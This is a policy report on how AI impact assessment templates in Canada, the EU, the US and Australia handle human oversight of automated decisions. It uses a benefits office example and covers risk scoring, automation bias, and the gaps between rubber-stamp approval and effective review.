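# How AI impact assessment templates define human oversight, and what they miss

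## What impact assessment templates are and what they mean by human oversight

An AI impact assessment is a structured study of how an AI system is likely to affect people, which an organisation carries out before putting the system into use. The organisation usually fills in a template, a standard form with questions about the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects and the safeguards around it. Regulators, standards bodies and companies have all written such templates. Depending on the template, the organisation filling it in may be the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, or the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its name. One of the safeguards is human oversight, meaning that people monitor the system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm.

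A public benefits office, for example, might be about to install a system that reads each application and recommends whether to grant the benefit. A caseworker would make the final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, names eligibility for social benefits among the decisions that organisations now automate. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) write in *Humans in the Loop* that such systems frequently harm the people the benefits are meant to help.

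If the office belonged to the Canadian federal government, the system would need an assessment even though a caseworker signs the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extends the rules to systems that only assist the officer who makes the final decision. The staff would have to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire for federal departments, and describe how the system assists or replaces the caseworker's judgement, what record it keeps of its recommendations, and how an applicant can challenge a refusal.

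The answers on oversight in a completed assessment can be short. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which uses an earlier version of the questionnaire, covers a machine learning model for the Employment Insurance programme. The model sorts a backlog of claims awaiting recalculation by whether the benefit rate would probably rise, fall or stay the same, so that the programme can close the no-change group and officers can work on the rest. It does not refuse benefits. Two questions deal with override, which means a reviewer rejecting or changing the system's output. The department answered yes when asked whether the system enables human override of its decisions (two points) and whether there is a process to log overrides (one point). Elsewhere in the form, it mentions randomised manual spot checks on the no-change claims and commits to having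 officers recalculate a file if the client makes an inquiry.

The department chose "partial automation", the option for systems that support an officer, but it is not clear that any officer looks at a no-change claim unless it turns up in a spot check or the claimant gets in touch. The worst case the department names is a claimant who is owed more money but whose claim the model wrongly puts in the no-change group. The department says the model accurately identifies no-change claims 90% of the time. The form does not record how many files agents spot-check, how long they spend on each, or how many mistakes they find.

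### The life of a template, from drafting to update

Canada's rules describe the whole cycle in the most detail. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a team with mixed expertise should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, because the result determines which safeguards the department must build in. The team completes it again just before the system goes into production, to confirm that the answers match the finished product. The department involves lawyers earlier, at the concept stage, before it develops or buys anything. The team also consults the department's privacy office and diversity specialists.

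The form records the assistant deputy minister (a senior civil servant) in charge of the programme. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes that official, or a substitute whom the deputy head names, responsible for the assessment. Higher-impact systems also need a peer review, for which the Government of Canada (2025) has issued a separate guide. After privacy officials review the form, the department publishes the final results on a public website in English and French. It must review, approve and update the results on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

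Departments report almost all of this themselves. The Secretariat maintains the tool and oversees compliance, but a department only has to "be prepared" to produce documentary evidence if asked.

The European counterpart is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which *Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and certain other deployers to complete before they start using a high-risk system. The template is still a draft. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, the European Commission invited comments until 15 January 2027 and asked for deployers willing to try the form on one of their own systems. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. Deployers will then send their results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the form when they consider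 that something in it has changed.

That last condition matters particularly for oversight. The benefits office's caseworkers might read every file in the first month and almost none by the twelfth, while the software and the written procedure stay the same. Under the European rule, someone in the office would have to notice the drift and regard it as a change. Canada's scheduled review would take place even if nobody noticed, though whether it would detect the drift depends on what the reviewing team has to look at.

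### From environmental and privacy forms to AI

Impact assessments for the environment, health, human rights and personal data existed before those for AI. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024) reviewed the literature on these earlier assessments and found much of the process that AI templates now set out: begin in the design phase, consult outsiders, hold senior management accountable, submit the report to an external authority, and keep it up to date.

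AI assessments began as extensions of existing privacy, data protection and social assessments and only later became a separate form, as Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) recount in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*. Some templates still reflect this origin. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, combines a data protection assessment with a fundamental rights assessment and starts with the personal data.

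The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published an early design for governments. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that public agencies review a system before acquiring it, disclose it, take public comments, allow a period for legal challenge, and later renew the assessment. Canada's directive took effect in April 2019, and *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how its designers have since kept revising the questions and scoring. Also in 2019, members of the US Congress proposed an Algorithmic Accountability Act. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, it would have required companies with large user bases to assess systems that affect sensitive parts of people's lives. In Europe, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out elements for a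 model template two years before the Commission published its draft.

Canada's assessment gives the public a smaller role than AI Now proposed. AI Now made the comment period a stage of the process, whereas the Canadian questionnaire has a scored question about consulting outsiders. On the Employment Insurance form, the department answered "no" to that question and scored zero.

Researchers had counted 38 different assessment methods by 2021, but there is little evidence about which design works. Bogucka and colleagues note that template developers seldom publish how they designed their templates, and even less often publish an evaluation of them.

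### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight usually classify it by the human's role. With a human in the loop, no decision or action takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In the benefits office, the first arrangement would hold every refusal letter until a caseworker clicks "approve". The second would send the letters each evening, except any that a caseworker had stopped.

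*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in running AI systems, argues that the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop is causal, and that the loop metaphor obscures this. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person could prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. An older scale of automation treats this difference as one more increment. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels.

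Neither position amounts to oversight by itself. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. When a caseworker must click "approve" on every refusal, the click meets the definition of a gate because no letter goes out without it, even if the caseworker never opens a file. If the caseworker approved 200 recommended refusals in an hour, at eighteen seconds each, the log would show a human decision in every case, but the caseworker would probably have missed even the obvious mistakes.

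So a well-prepared person on the loop, who can step in without handling every case, may protect applicants better than a person in the loop who signs off on every case. Baum and Laux relate this to EU law. Data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a perfunctory human sign-off could be enough to avoid the restriction, whereas the AI Act calls for effective oversight. EDPS likewise lists as a wrong assumption the idea that having a human supervisor means there is no automated decision-making.

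A minor objection to the taxonomy is that it defines oversight as an on-the-loop role, which sounds odd for a caseworker who studies every file and regularly sends bad refusals back. Baum and Laux reply that such a person has two roles, running the process and watching it, and that these conflict because doing the work brings familiarity but reduces some critical distance. They suggest adding a second overseer, further from the front line, who looks at patterns across cases, or a display that shows where the caseworker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Whichever terms are used, a record of clicks is poor evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

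The taxonomy also divides on-the-loop roles by timing. A synchronous overseer can stop a decision before it takes effect. An asynchronous overseer reads logs or audits past cases and corrects the system's future behaviour. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux think this may still work for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) when live supervision does not. The Employment Insurance spot checks show why a form should record timing. Human agents who check a claim before the programme closes it can still save that claimant's money. After closure, their findings mainly help later claimants unless someone reopens the file. The department did not specify in its answers whether the checks happen before or after closure.

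When human approval becomes a rubber stamp, the cause is often automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation, such as when a caseworker confirms a refusal even though the applicant's payslips contradict it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when nobody notices that a medical report is missing because the screen shows no warning.

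### Six parts of oversight

If the human's position determines so little, a template has to cover the conditions under which that human works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent list of these conditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. (Baum and Laux are among the co-authors, so the two papers are not independent.) They define oversight as a deliberate activity that someone must explicitly assign, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. To monitor a system, overseers need relevant, timely information and the ability to notice and interpret it. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible in the situation.

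The table regroups these conditions into six parts for use on a form. Each part has a question that the benefits office could answer in a way an outsider could verify.

| Part | What it covers | Example for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When a human must take part | Which refusals may go out without a caseworker's approval, and under what rule? |
| Person | The reviewer's competence and authority | Who reviews refusals, with what training, and can that person reverse one without a manager's consent? |
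| Information | What the reviewer can see and notice | Does the reviewer see the applicant's documents, or only the recommendation? |
| Time | How long the reviewer has | How many files does each reviewer handle in a day? |
| Power to intervene | Whether the reviewer can actually change or stop something | Can the reviewer halt a letter before it leaves, and who can switch the system off? |
| Measurement | How anyone knows whether oversight works | Of the wrong refusals in a test batch, how many did reviewers catch? |

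Someone can have authority without the power to intervene, although the two look alike. A caseworker may have permission to reverse a refusal while the software offers no way to do it, or allows it only after the letter has gone out. The EDPS also distinguishes them, counting as two wrong assumptions that operators have the authority to decide and that they have appropriate mechanisms to override the system. Time should be listed separately because too little of it can undo the other conditions. A trained reviewer with full access to the file and authority to reverse the decision will still miss things if they have only eighteen seconds per case.

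Operationalizing a principle such as "humans must oversee the system" here means turning it into questions whose answers someone can check. Gaube and colleagues tried this with their own template, which they applied to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down who did what exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the exercise can uncover a flaw on paper. The team did not measure whether anyone's oversight improved afterwards.

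An answer about human oversight can be easy to check but fail to show whether the oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe a range of tests from checklists to trials. A checklist might ask whether a stop button exists or whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. An auditor can tick these items off quickly, but the ticks would look the same for a careful reviewer and for one who approves everything. In a trial, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. This tests oversight directly, but it requires specialists, and the results may not carry over from one office to another. The trial might also need repeating after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest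 combining the two methods, with a trial where the checklist gives no clear result.

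## How a risk score decides whether a human must be involved

In Canada, a risk score determines whether a human must take part in an automated federal decision. When a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), the tool adds up points for the department's answers and converts the total into one of four impact levels. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A difference of a few points could therefore determine whether a caseworker must approve a benefits office's refusals.

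A department must establish that the directive covers a system before scoring it, so some systems never receive a score. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, because of that agency's founding statute. It covers software that replaces or assists human judgement. A tool that only applies an age limit written into the regulations does neither, so it is not covered. If that tool rejected an adult because the file contained the wrong date of birth, no impact level would require anyone to look at the case.

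### How the points add up

In the current tool, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described it in May 2026, 65 questions add to a raw impact score, which measures the risks of automating the decision. Another 41 add to a mitigation score, which measures how the department manages those risks.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
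| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The current score equals the raw score unless the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, in which case the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The current score as a percentage of 169 then determines the level: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

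Kaye reports that the Secretariat sets each question's points by judging its significance against the others. Using personal data raises the score. In the current version, questions about data carry up to 55 points. Up to 52 points, less than a third of the total, come from questions about the effects on people, including their rights, health and income, and whether the decision can be reversed.

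The score that triggers human involvement measures the riskiness of the whole project, and harm to the applicant is only one component. A system with every available point for impact and for the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. It would need 27 more from the other areas to reach Level III. The project, system, algorithm and data areas can add up to 109 points, enough for Level III without any points for impact. Real systems are unlikely to sit at either extreme, since software that makes serious decisions about people usually handles their personal data too.

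Scores from different years are hard to compare. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46. The Employment Insurance form from the previous section scored 30 raw points and was rated Level I. Another form from Employment and Social Development Canada, for a system that prioritises claim recalculations, scored 27 but was rated Level II. A score of 27 out of 126 is 21%, which would be Level I, so that form probably used a version with a lower maximum.

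### One system at two levels

Suppose the benefits office's system scores 90 raw points and 50 mitigation points. The mitigation score is 65% of its maximum, so nothing is deducted from the raw score. Ninety points is 53% of the maximum raw score of 169, which puts the system at Level III, so a caseworker must make the final decision.

The office then improves its data checks, privacy protections and record-keeping until it has 62 mitigation points. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so 62 is just enough. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score:

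90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%

The system is now at Level II and may refuse an application without a caseworker. The applicants and the consequences of a refusal have not changed. The office would have received no deduction with 61 mitigation points, and the same 15% with all 77.

The deduction removes the requirement for a human decision only for systems with raw scores from 87 to 99, which barely meet the threshold for that requirement. Systems with higher scores stay at Level III or IV even with full mitigation points. The deduction can also lower a system from Level II to I or from Level IV to III, but neither change affects whether a human must make the decision.

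When a department misses the mitigation threshold, its raw score stands, as two published assessments show. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), reported a raw score of 52, a mitigation score of 35 and a current score of 52 for a Level II system. If the department used the version with a mitigation maximum of 46, it needed 37 points and fell two short. The Employment Insurance form had 29 mitigation points and also received no deduction. Both results are consistent with the Secretariat's formula, but neither is an example of the deduction being applied.

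The Secretariat also states that carrying out the measures the directive requires "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This is compatible with the deduction because the level depends on the answers on a completed form, and later work doesn't change it until the department completes a new one. An office that planned for Level III at the design stage could therefore add safeguards during development, report them on the second form it completes before launch, and end up at Level II.

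Relaxing the other requirements makes sense if better data and stronger privacy protections reduce the risk. But the deduction lets one safeguard substitute for another. A privacy assessment protects an applicant's information, but it does not help someone whose payslips the system has misread.

### Whether the deduction depends on override

Employment and Social Development Canada earned three points for its answers to the two override questions on the Employment Insurance form, which used an earlier version of the tool. If those questions carry the same points today, they account for three of the 77 mitigation points.

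A department needs only 62 points for the deduction, so it can miss 15. If it answered "no" to both override questions, it could still earn 74. If it also consulted nobody, it would lose another ten and could still earn 64. The deduction would depend on the override questions only if they were worth more than 15 points together, and 15 is five times their earlier value. Under the earlier maximum of 46, a department could miss nine points, so the deduction didn't depend on the override questions then either.

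A department can therefore score well enough to avoid a mandatory human decision without giving anyone the means to override the system. Other provisions might still require it to allow overrides.

The override points could also move the system down a level. Suppose the office has 59 mitigation points, then adds an override function and a log, which bring it to 62 and move the system from Level III to Level II. In Baum and Laux's terms, it has exchanged a gate for a switch. Refusals that once needed a caseworker before taking effect now go out unless someone steps in. That could be a good exchange if a trained person watches the refusals closely and has time to stop them, but the "yes" on the form earns the same points even if nobody ever uses the override function.

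### What happens when the department does not know

The Secretariat instructs departments to answer every question and to "select the lowest score option" when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But the same rule makes a system look safer when a department cannot answer a question about risk.

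Consider the office with 90 raw points again. Suppose its staff do not know how long the effects of a wrong refusal last, or how the supplier's algorithm arrives at its output. If choosing the lowest options costs the score six points, the total falls to 84, which is just under 50%. The system is at Level II without any deduction, and the caseworker is optional. (Scores of 85 and 86 fall between the published bands, which jump from 50% to 51%.)

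An office that investigates its system thoroughly may face stricter duties than one that does not. Similarly, the start page of an older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays Level I, the lowest impact level, and a score of zero before anyone has answered a question.

The second form should help, because staff will know more by then. But some unknowns that matter for oversight, such as how often the system wrongly refuses people, may become clear only after months of use. Answers of "unknown" to risk questions could instead get the highest score until the department finds out. That would push some harmless systems up a level for a while, but it would give departments a reason to investigate.

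### What the directive requires at each level

The government revised the directive in 2025, and the human involvement rule was among the provisions under review. The table compares the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text with the proposal the Government of Canada circulated in November 2024, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Requirement | 2023 text | November 2024 proposal |
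|---|---|---|
| Human involvement, Levels I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement | The same, but humans take part in quality assurance and can override decisions |
| Human involvement, Levels III and IV | Specific points for human intervention, and a human makes the final decision | Clearly defined human involvement; humans review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, can override them, and make the final decision |
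| Training, Level II | Documentation only | Role-based training in using and explaining the system |
| Training, Level III | Documentation and training courses | Recurring training that also covers technical aspects |
| Approval, Level II | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| Approval, Level III | Deputy head | Deputy head |

In both texts, the requirement that "the final decision must be made by a human" applies only at Levels III and IV. The proposal's main addition is a description of what people are supposed to do. It keeps them involved at the lower levels, and at the upper levels it requires them to review the output as well as issue the decision.

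The proposal would also require departments to document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and to use the findings to identify and correct problems. For example, if the records showed that caseworkers in one office reversed 8% of refusals and those in another reversed none, someone should check whether the second office had better software or less attentive staff. The 2023 text required departments to monitor outcomes but did not mention overrides.

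The government adopted at least part of the proposal. Consultation ran until 8 January 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, and the amended directive followed on 24 June. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists transparency, senior-level accountability, and testing and monitoring among the areas the amended directive strengthened. The Secretariat's May 2026 guidance cites a duty to approve updated assessments and a second reporting requirement, both of which were in the proposal but not in the 2023 text.

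The final text differs from the proposal. The May 2026 guidance places legal consultation at subsection 6.3.12, where the proposal had it at 6.3.10, so the drafters probably added provisions. The adopted wording on override may differ too. The boundary between Levels II and III is more certain, since both texts contain it and the 2026 guidance still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

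A single 15% deduction that moves a system from Level III to Level II therefore relaxes several protections. Under the proposal, a caseworker no longer has to make the final decision, training becomes lighter, and approval passes from the head of the department to an assistant deputy minister. The outside peer review also shrinks from at least two experts to one.

### Tiers in the United States and Australia

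American federal agencies use a single threshold instead of a points score. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for the agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies using high-impact AI must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and training for its operators.

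OMB requires the agency to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suitable for the use and, where practicable, to have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. This is broader than the Canadian rule because it covers intervention while the system runs and what happens when it fails. It is also less definite, because OMB does not require a human to make the final decision in every high-impact case and lets the agency judge what is suitable. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice with a written justification.

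The words "principal basis" are open to dispute for a system like the one in the benefits office. An agency could argue that the caseworker's judgement is the principal basis for a refusal and the software's recommendation is only one input. That would be hard to defend if caseworkers accepted nearly every recommendation, but someone would first have to count how often they did. Canada avoids this argument because its directive also covers systems that only assist an officer.

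Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees digital policy for the federal government, uses a risk matrix in its AI impact assessment tool. Staff rate the likelihood and consequence of several kinds of harm. If all the risks are low, the assessing agency can stop after the initial assessment. Otherwise it answers a fuller set of questions, including ones about operator training and whether people can intervene or disengage the system. A higher rating leads to more questions and more senior scrutiny, but it doesn't trigger a fixed rule about who makes the final decision, as it does in Canada.

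Australia's matrix gives staff more room than Canada's point scale to consider the particular system, but also to rate its risks optimistically. Canada's scale lets an outsider recompute the level from the published answers. With the matrix, the outsider has to ask why staff thought a wrongful refusal was "unlikely", and the answer may depend on error rates that nobody has measured yet.

### Are tiers a good way to allocate reviewers?

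The main argument for tiers is that reviewers are scarce. Suppose the benefits office has six caseworkers with 45 working hours a day between them. One system recommends 200 refusals a day and another processes 2,000 changes of address. If the caseworkers review only the refusals, they have 13.5 minutes for each. If they also review the address changes, they have about 74 seconds per item. Requiring human review of every automated decision would therefore leave the people facing a refusal worse off.

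Tiers also let the department decide in advance whether a human must be involved. A manager with a backlog cannot quietly drop the caseworkers from a Level III system, because the department has published the level and the rule that goes with it. Without such a rule, managers would have to weigh human involvement every week against the pressure to process more files.

The objection is that a risk tier determines whether a human must be involved, but not what that person can do. The EDPS considers oversight meaningful when people's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, rather than serving as a procedural formality. A system labeled Level III could have either kind of oversight, and its caseworker could approve each refusal in eighteen seconds.

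The directive covers the trigger more fully than the other five parts of oversight in the previous section. It also has some provisions on the reviewer's training, and the 2024 proposal has some on the power to override and the recording of overrides. Neither text sets a minimum time per case or specifies which documents the reviewer must see. A requirement to review outputs "for accuracy and appropriateness" implies that the caseworker should look at the applicant's evidence, but a department could formally comply by showing the caseworker only the recommendation.

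Tiers are still useful despite this objection, because the caseworkers have their thirteen and a half minutes only if some rule spares them from reviewing address changes. But the department should treat the level as a first step in planning oversight. Once the AIA returns Level III, the form could include questions about how many cases each reviewer will handle per day and what they will see. The department could also recalculate its staffing whenever the number of cases rises.

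Another weakness is that each system gets a single level, even though the stakes vary from case to case. At Level II, the same software might refuse one applicant a small supplement and another the money for next month's rent, with no human involved in either decision. The office could send some cases to a caseworker, such as every refusal above a certain amount. The directive permits this at any level because its rules on human involvement are minimums, but an office that has just lowered its system's score enough to reach Level II has little incentive to do it.

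## What rights-based templates ask about oversight

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, rather than using a points score. It divides duties between the provider that makes a system and the deployer that uses it, so the benefits office would share responsibility for oversight with its software supplier. As a public body, the office would also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which concentrates on harm to people's rights, whereas the Canadian questionnaire scores the whole project. But the Act lets the office describe its oversight "according to the instructions for use", which the supplier writes.

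### How the Act divides the work

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some latitude.

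For the benefits software, the supplier might write a manual that lists the kinds of payslip the system misreads, display a warning about over-reliance, show reasons for each recommendation, and add a "reject" button and a switch that halts all outgoing letters. Using the switch requires a plan for pending applications. If the office stops the system on a Friday with 300 applications in the queue, someone has to pass them to caseworkers, or the stop will delay people's money.

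Article 14 allows two kinds of oversight measure, and the provider identifies both. The provider builds the first kind into the system, and the deployer carries out the second.

*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with their existing internal governance rules.

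The table sets these duties against the six parts of oversight from the first section, with what Article 27 adds for the FRIA.

| Part | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) | FRIA (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Measures that fit the risk, autonomy and context | Follow the instructions | Describe the process that will include the system |
| Person | Design for the people who will oversee | Competence, training and authority | Describe how oversight works in practice |
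| Information | Make limits and outputs understandable | Monitor according to the instructions | The same description |
| Time | No minimum | "Necessary support", without a minimum | Frequency of use, but not time per case |
| Power to intervene | Override and stop functions | Authority, and a duty to suspend a risky system | The same description |
| Measurement | Make anomalies detectable | Keep logs, report risks and serious incidents | No test results |

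None of the three articles requires a human to make the final decision on a benefit, as Canada does at Levels III and IV. The Act comes closest with its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where it considers this disproportionate. A rule that a person must decide the benefits office's cases would have to come from elsewhere, such as data protection law.

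The division of labour makes sense for anything that depends on the software. The office cannot add a stop function to a product it merely licenses, and the supplier cannot choose which caseworkers the office hires. Automation bias fits the division less well. The 2025 paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* calls the split of responsibility for it asymmetric, and finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning on the screen is the supplier's job. A target of 200 files an hour is the office's doing, and the supplier may never hear of it. (Whether such a warning helps even a caseworker with plenty of time is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

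### "According to the instructions for use"

Only some deployers have to record any of this in a FRIA. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It excludes critical infrastructure. A private company that screens job applicants with high-risk software must assign competent overseers under Article 26, but does not have to describe them in a FRIA. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a summary from a Spanish consumer federation, criticises this limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards for the assessments that are carried out.

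Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's copy of the original provision, lists six elements:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- the period and frequency of use
- the categories of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- "the implementation of human oversight measures, according to the instructions for use"
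- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

Suppose the supplier's manual tells the office that a trained operator should review each recommendation before acting on it and can reject it with the override function. The office could then write:

> Trained caseworkers oversee the system according to the provider's instructions for use. They review each recommended refusal before it takes effect and can override it.

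This description of oversight agrees with the instructions but adds almost nothing to the manual except the word "caseworkers". It could come from an office where caseworkers spend thirteen minutes on each file or one where they spend eighteen seconds.

The text gives fair support to a stricter reading. The deployer has to describe the *implementation* of the measures, and the supplier's manual cannot contain that because the supplier doesn't know how the office will organise its staff. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the supplier's measures. Mishcon de Reya also reproduces a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law) which says that deployers are best placed to understand how they will use the system in practice. On this reading, the number of reviewers and their workload belong in the answer. But Article 27 doesn't mention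 staffing, time or results, so an office that wanted to do the minimum could argue for leaving them out.

A manual may also omit something important, such as a maximum caseload. The office then has no limit to implement, and its description can leave out caseloads without departing from the instructions. Suppliers have little commercial reason to fill this gap, because an instruction to spend at least ten minutes on each file would make the product look less like a way to save labour.

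An office can still reasonably borrow from the manual. The supplier has probably seen the system fail in ways the office has not, and a caseworker who knows that the software misreads handwritten payslips can look out for them. An office that wrote its oversight plan from scratch might miss such failures. A sensible office would copy the known failures into its assessment and then add the local facts.

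Article 27 also lets a deployer rely, in "similar cases", on an earlier fundamental rights assessment or on one that the provider has carried out. Two benefits offices might use the same software and each handle 200 recommended refusals a day. The first has six caseworkers with 45 hours a day between them, or 13.5 minutes per refusal. The second has two caseworkers with 15 hours, or 4.5 minutes per refusal. If the second office treats the cases as similar because the software is identical, it could submit the first office's description of oversight even though its caseworkers have a third of the time for each refusal.

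An office that builds its own system is also the provider, so it reports that it follows instructions it wrote itself.

### The Commission's draft template

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, drafted the FRIA template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's announcement of 16 November 2026, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and includes questions to guide deployers through the assessment. Article 27(1) lists oversight separately, between the risks to people and the measures for when something goes wrong.

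A draft explanatory notice accompanying the form covers which deployers need an assessment, when they need to carry it out, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission could most usefully settle how far a deployer may repeat the instructions for use under that last topic. A sentence telling deployers to describe their own staffing would remove much of the doubt about the word "implementation".

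Deployers will have to use the final template, which the Commission also plans to offer as an automated tool on the Act's online information platform. Comments on the draft close on 15 January 2027. Deployers who wanted to test it had until 4 December 2026 to express interest. If too many volunteered, the AI Office may select a group balanced by area of use, type and size of deployer, and country.

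Such a test can show whether people understand the questions and how long the form takes, but it would be less good at showing whether the answers are true. To find that out, someone would have to sit with the reviewers, or look at their logs, and compare what they do with what the deployer wrote. The AI Office would learn more about the oversight questions from a handful of these checks than from another hundred completed forms.

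The legal structure already provides half of a useful figure. Deployers must state how often they intend to use the system, so the benefits office would report about 200 recommended refusals a day. If it also had to report the hours available for review, any reader could work out the time per case. With a question about test results as well, the office's answer might look like this:

> Six caseworkers together spend 45 hours a day reviewing about 200 recommended refusals, or 13.5 minutes per refusal. They see the applicant's documents beside the recommendation and can reverse it without a manager's consent. In a pilot, we placed 20 known mistakes among real cases, and the caseworkers caught 14.

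The numbers are invented, but an office could collect real ones in a short pilot, and an authority could check them. The last sentence also shows that the caseworkers missed six of the 20 mistakes, a problem the shorter answer would leave out.

Complaints, which the sixth element covers, could help to check the fifth. If applicants overturn many refusals that caseworkers had approved, the caseworkers are probably missing errors. A low number of successful appeals would not show that caseworkers are catching errors, because people who lose a benefit may not know that software was involved or may lack the energy to appeal. Article 26 requires the office to tell applicants that they are subject to the system, which should help with the first problem.

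The EU's rights agency, FRA, accepts that self-assessments matter but says that they work only with independent oversight from well-resourced bodies. Recital 96 of the EU AI Act says that deployers "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society in the assessment, so a deployer may complete the form without speaking to anyone affected.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

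The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, before most of its high-risk rules had begun to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed two paragraphs of Article 27, both about overlap with the data protection impact assessment, a separate form that European law requires for risky uses of personal data. It did not change the six elements of the FRIA, including the phrase about instructions for use.

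Under the old wording, the FRIA had to "complement" a data protection assessment that already met one of the obligations. Under the new wording, the deployer may cross-reference the relevant section of that assessment in the FRIA or copy it across. The AI Office's template must offer this option where relevant.

This should save work and reduce the risk that two documents describe the same system differently, but it could also weaken the answer on oversight. A data protection assessment often discusses human involvement to establish whether a decision is "based solely on automated processing". The benefits office might have written there that a caseworker signs every refusal, so the restriction on such decisions does not apply. If the office now cross-refers to that passage, its answer will state that a human is present without explaining how oversight works.

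The new paragraph lets a deployer cross-refer to an earlier assessment only if that assessment already meets the obligation. A sentence about who signs the letter arguably does not describe how anyone implements oversight, so an authority could rely on this limit to require the office to write more.

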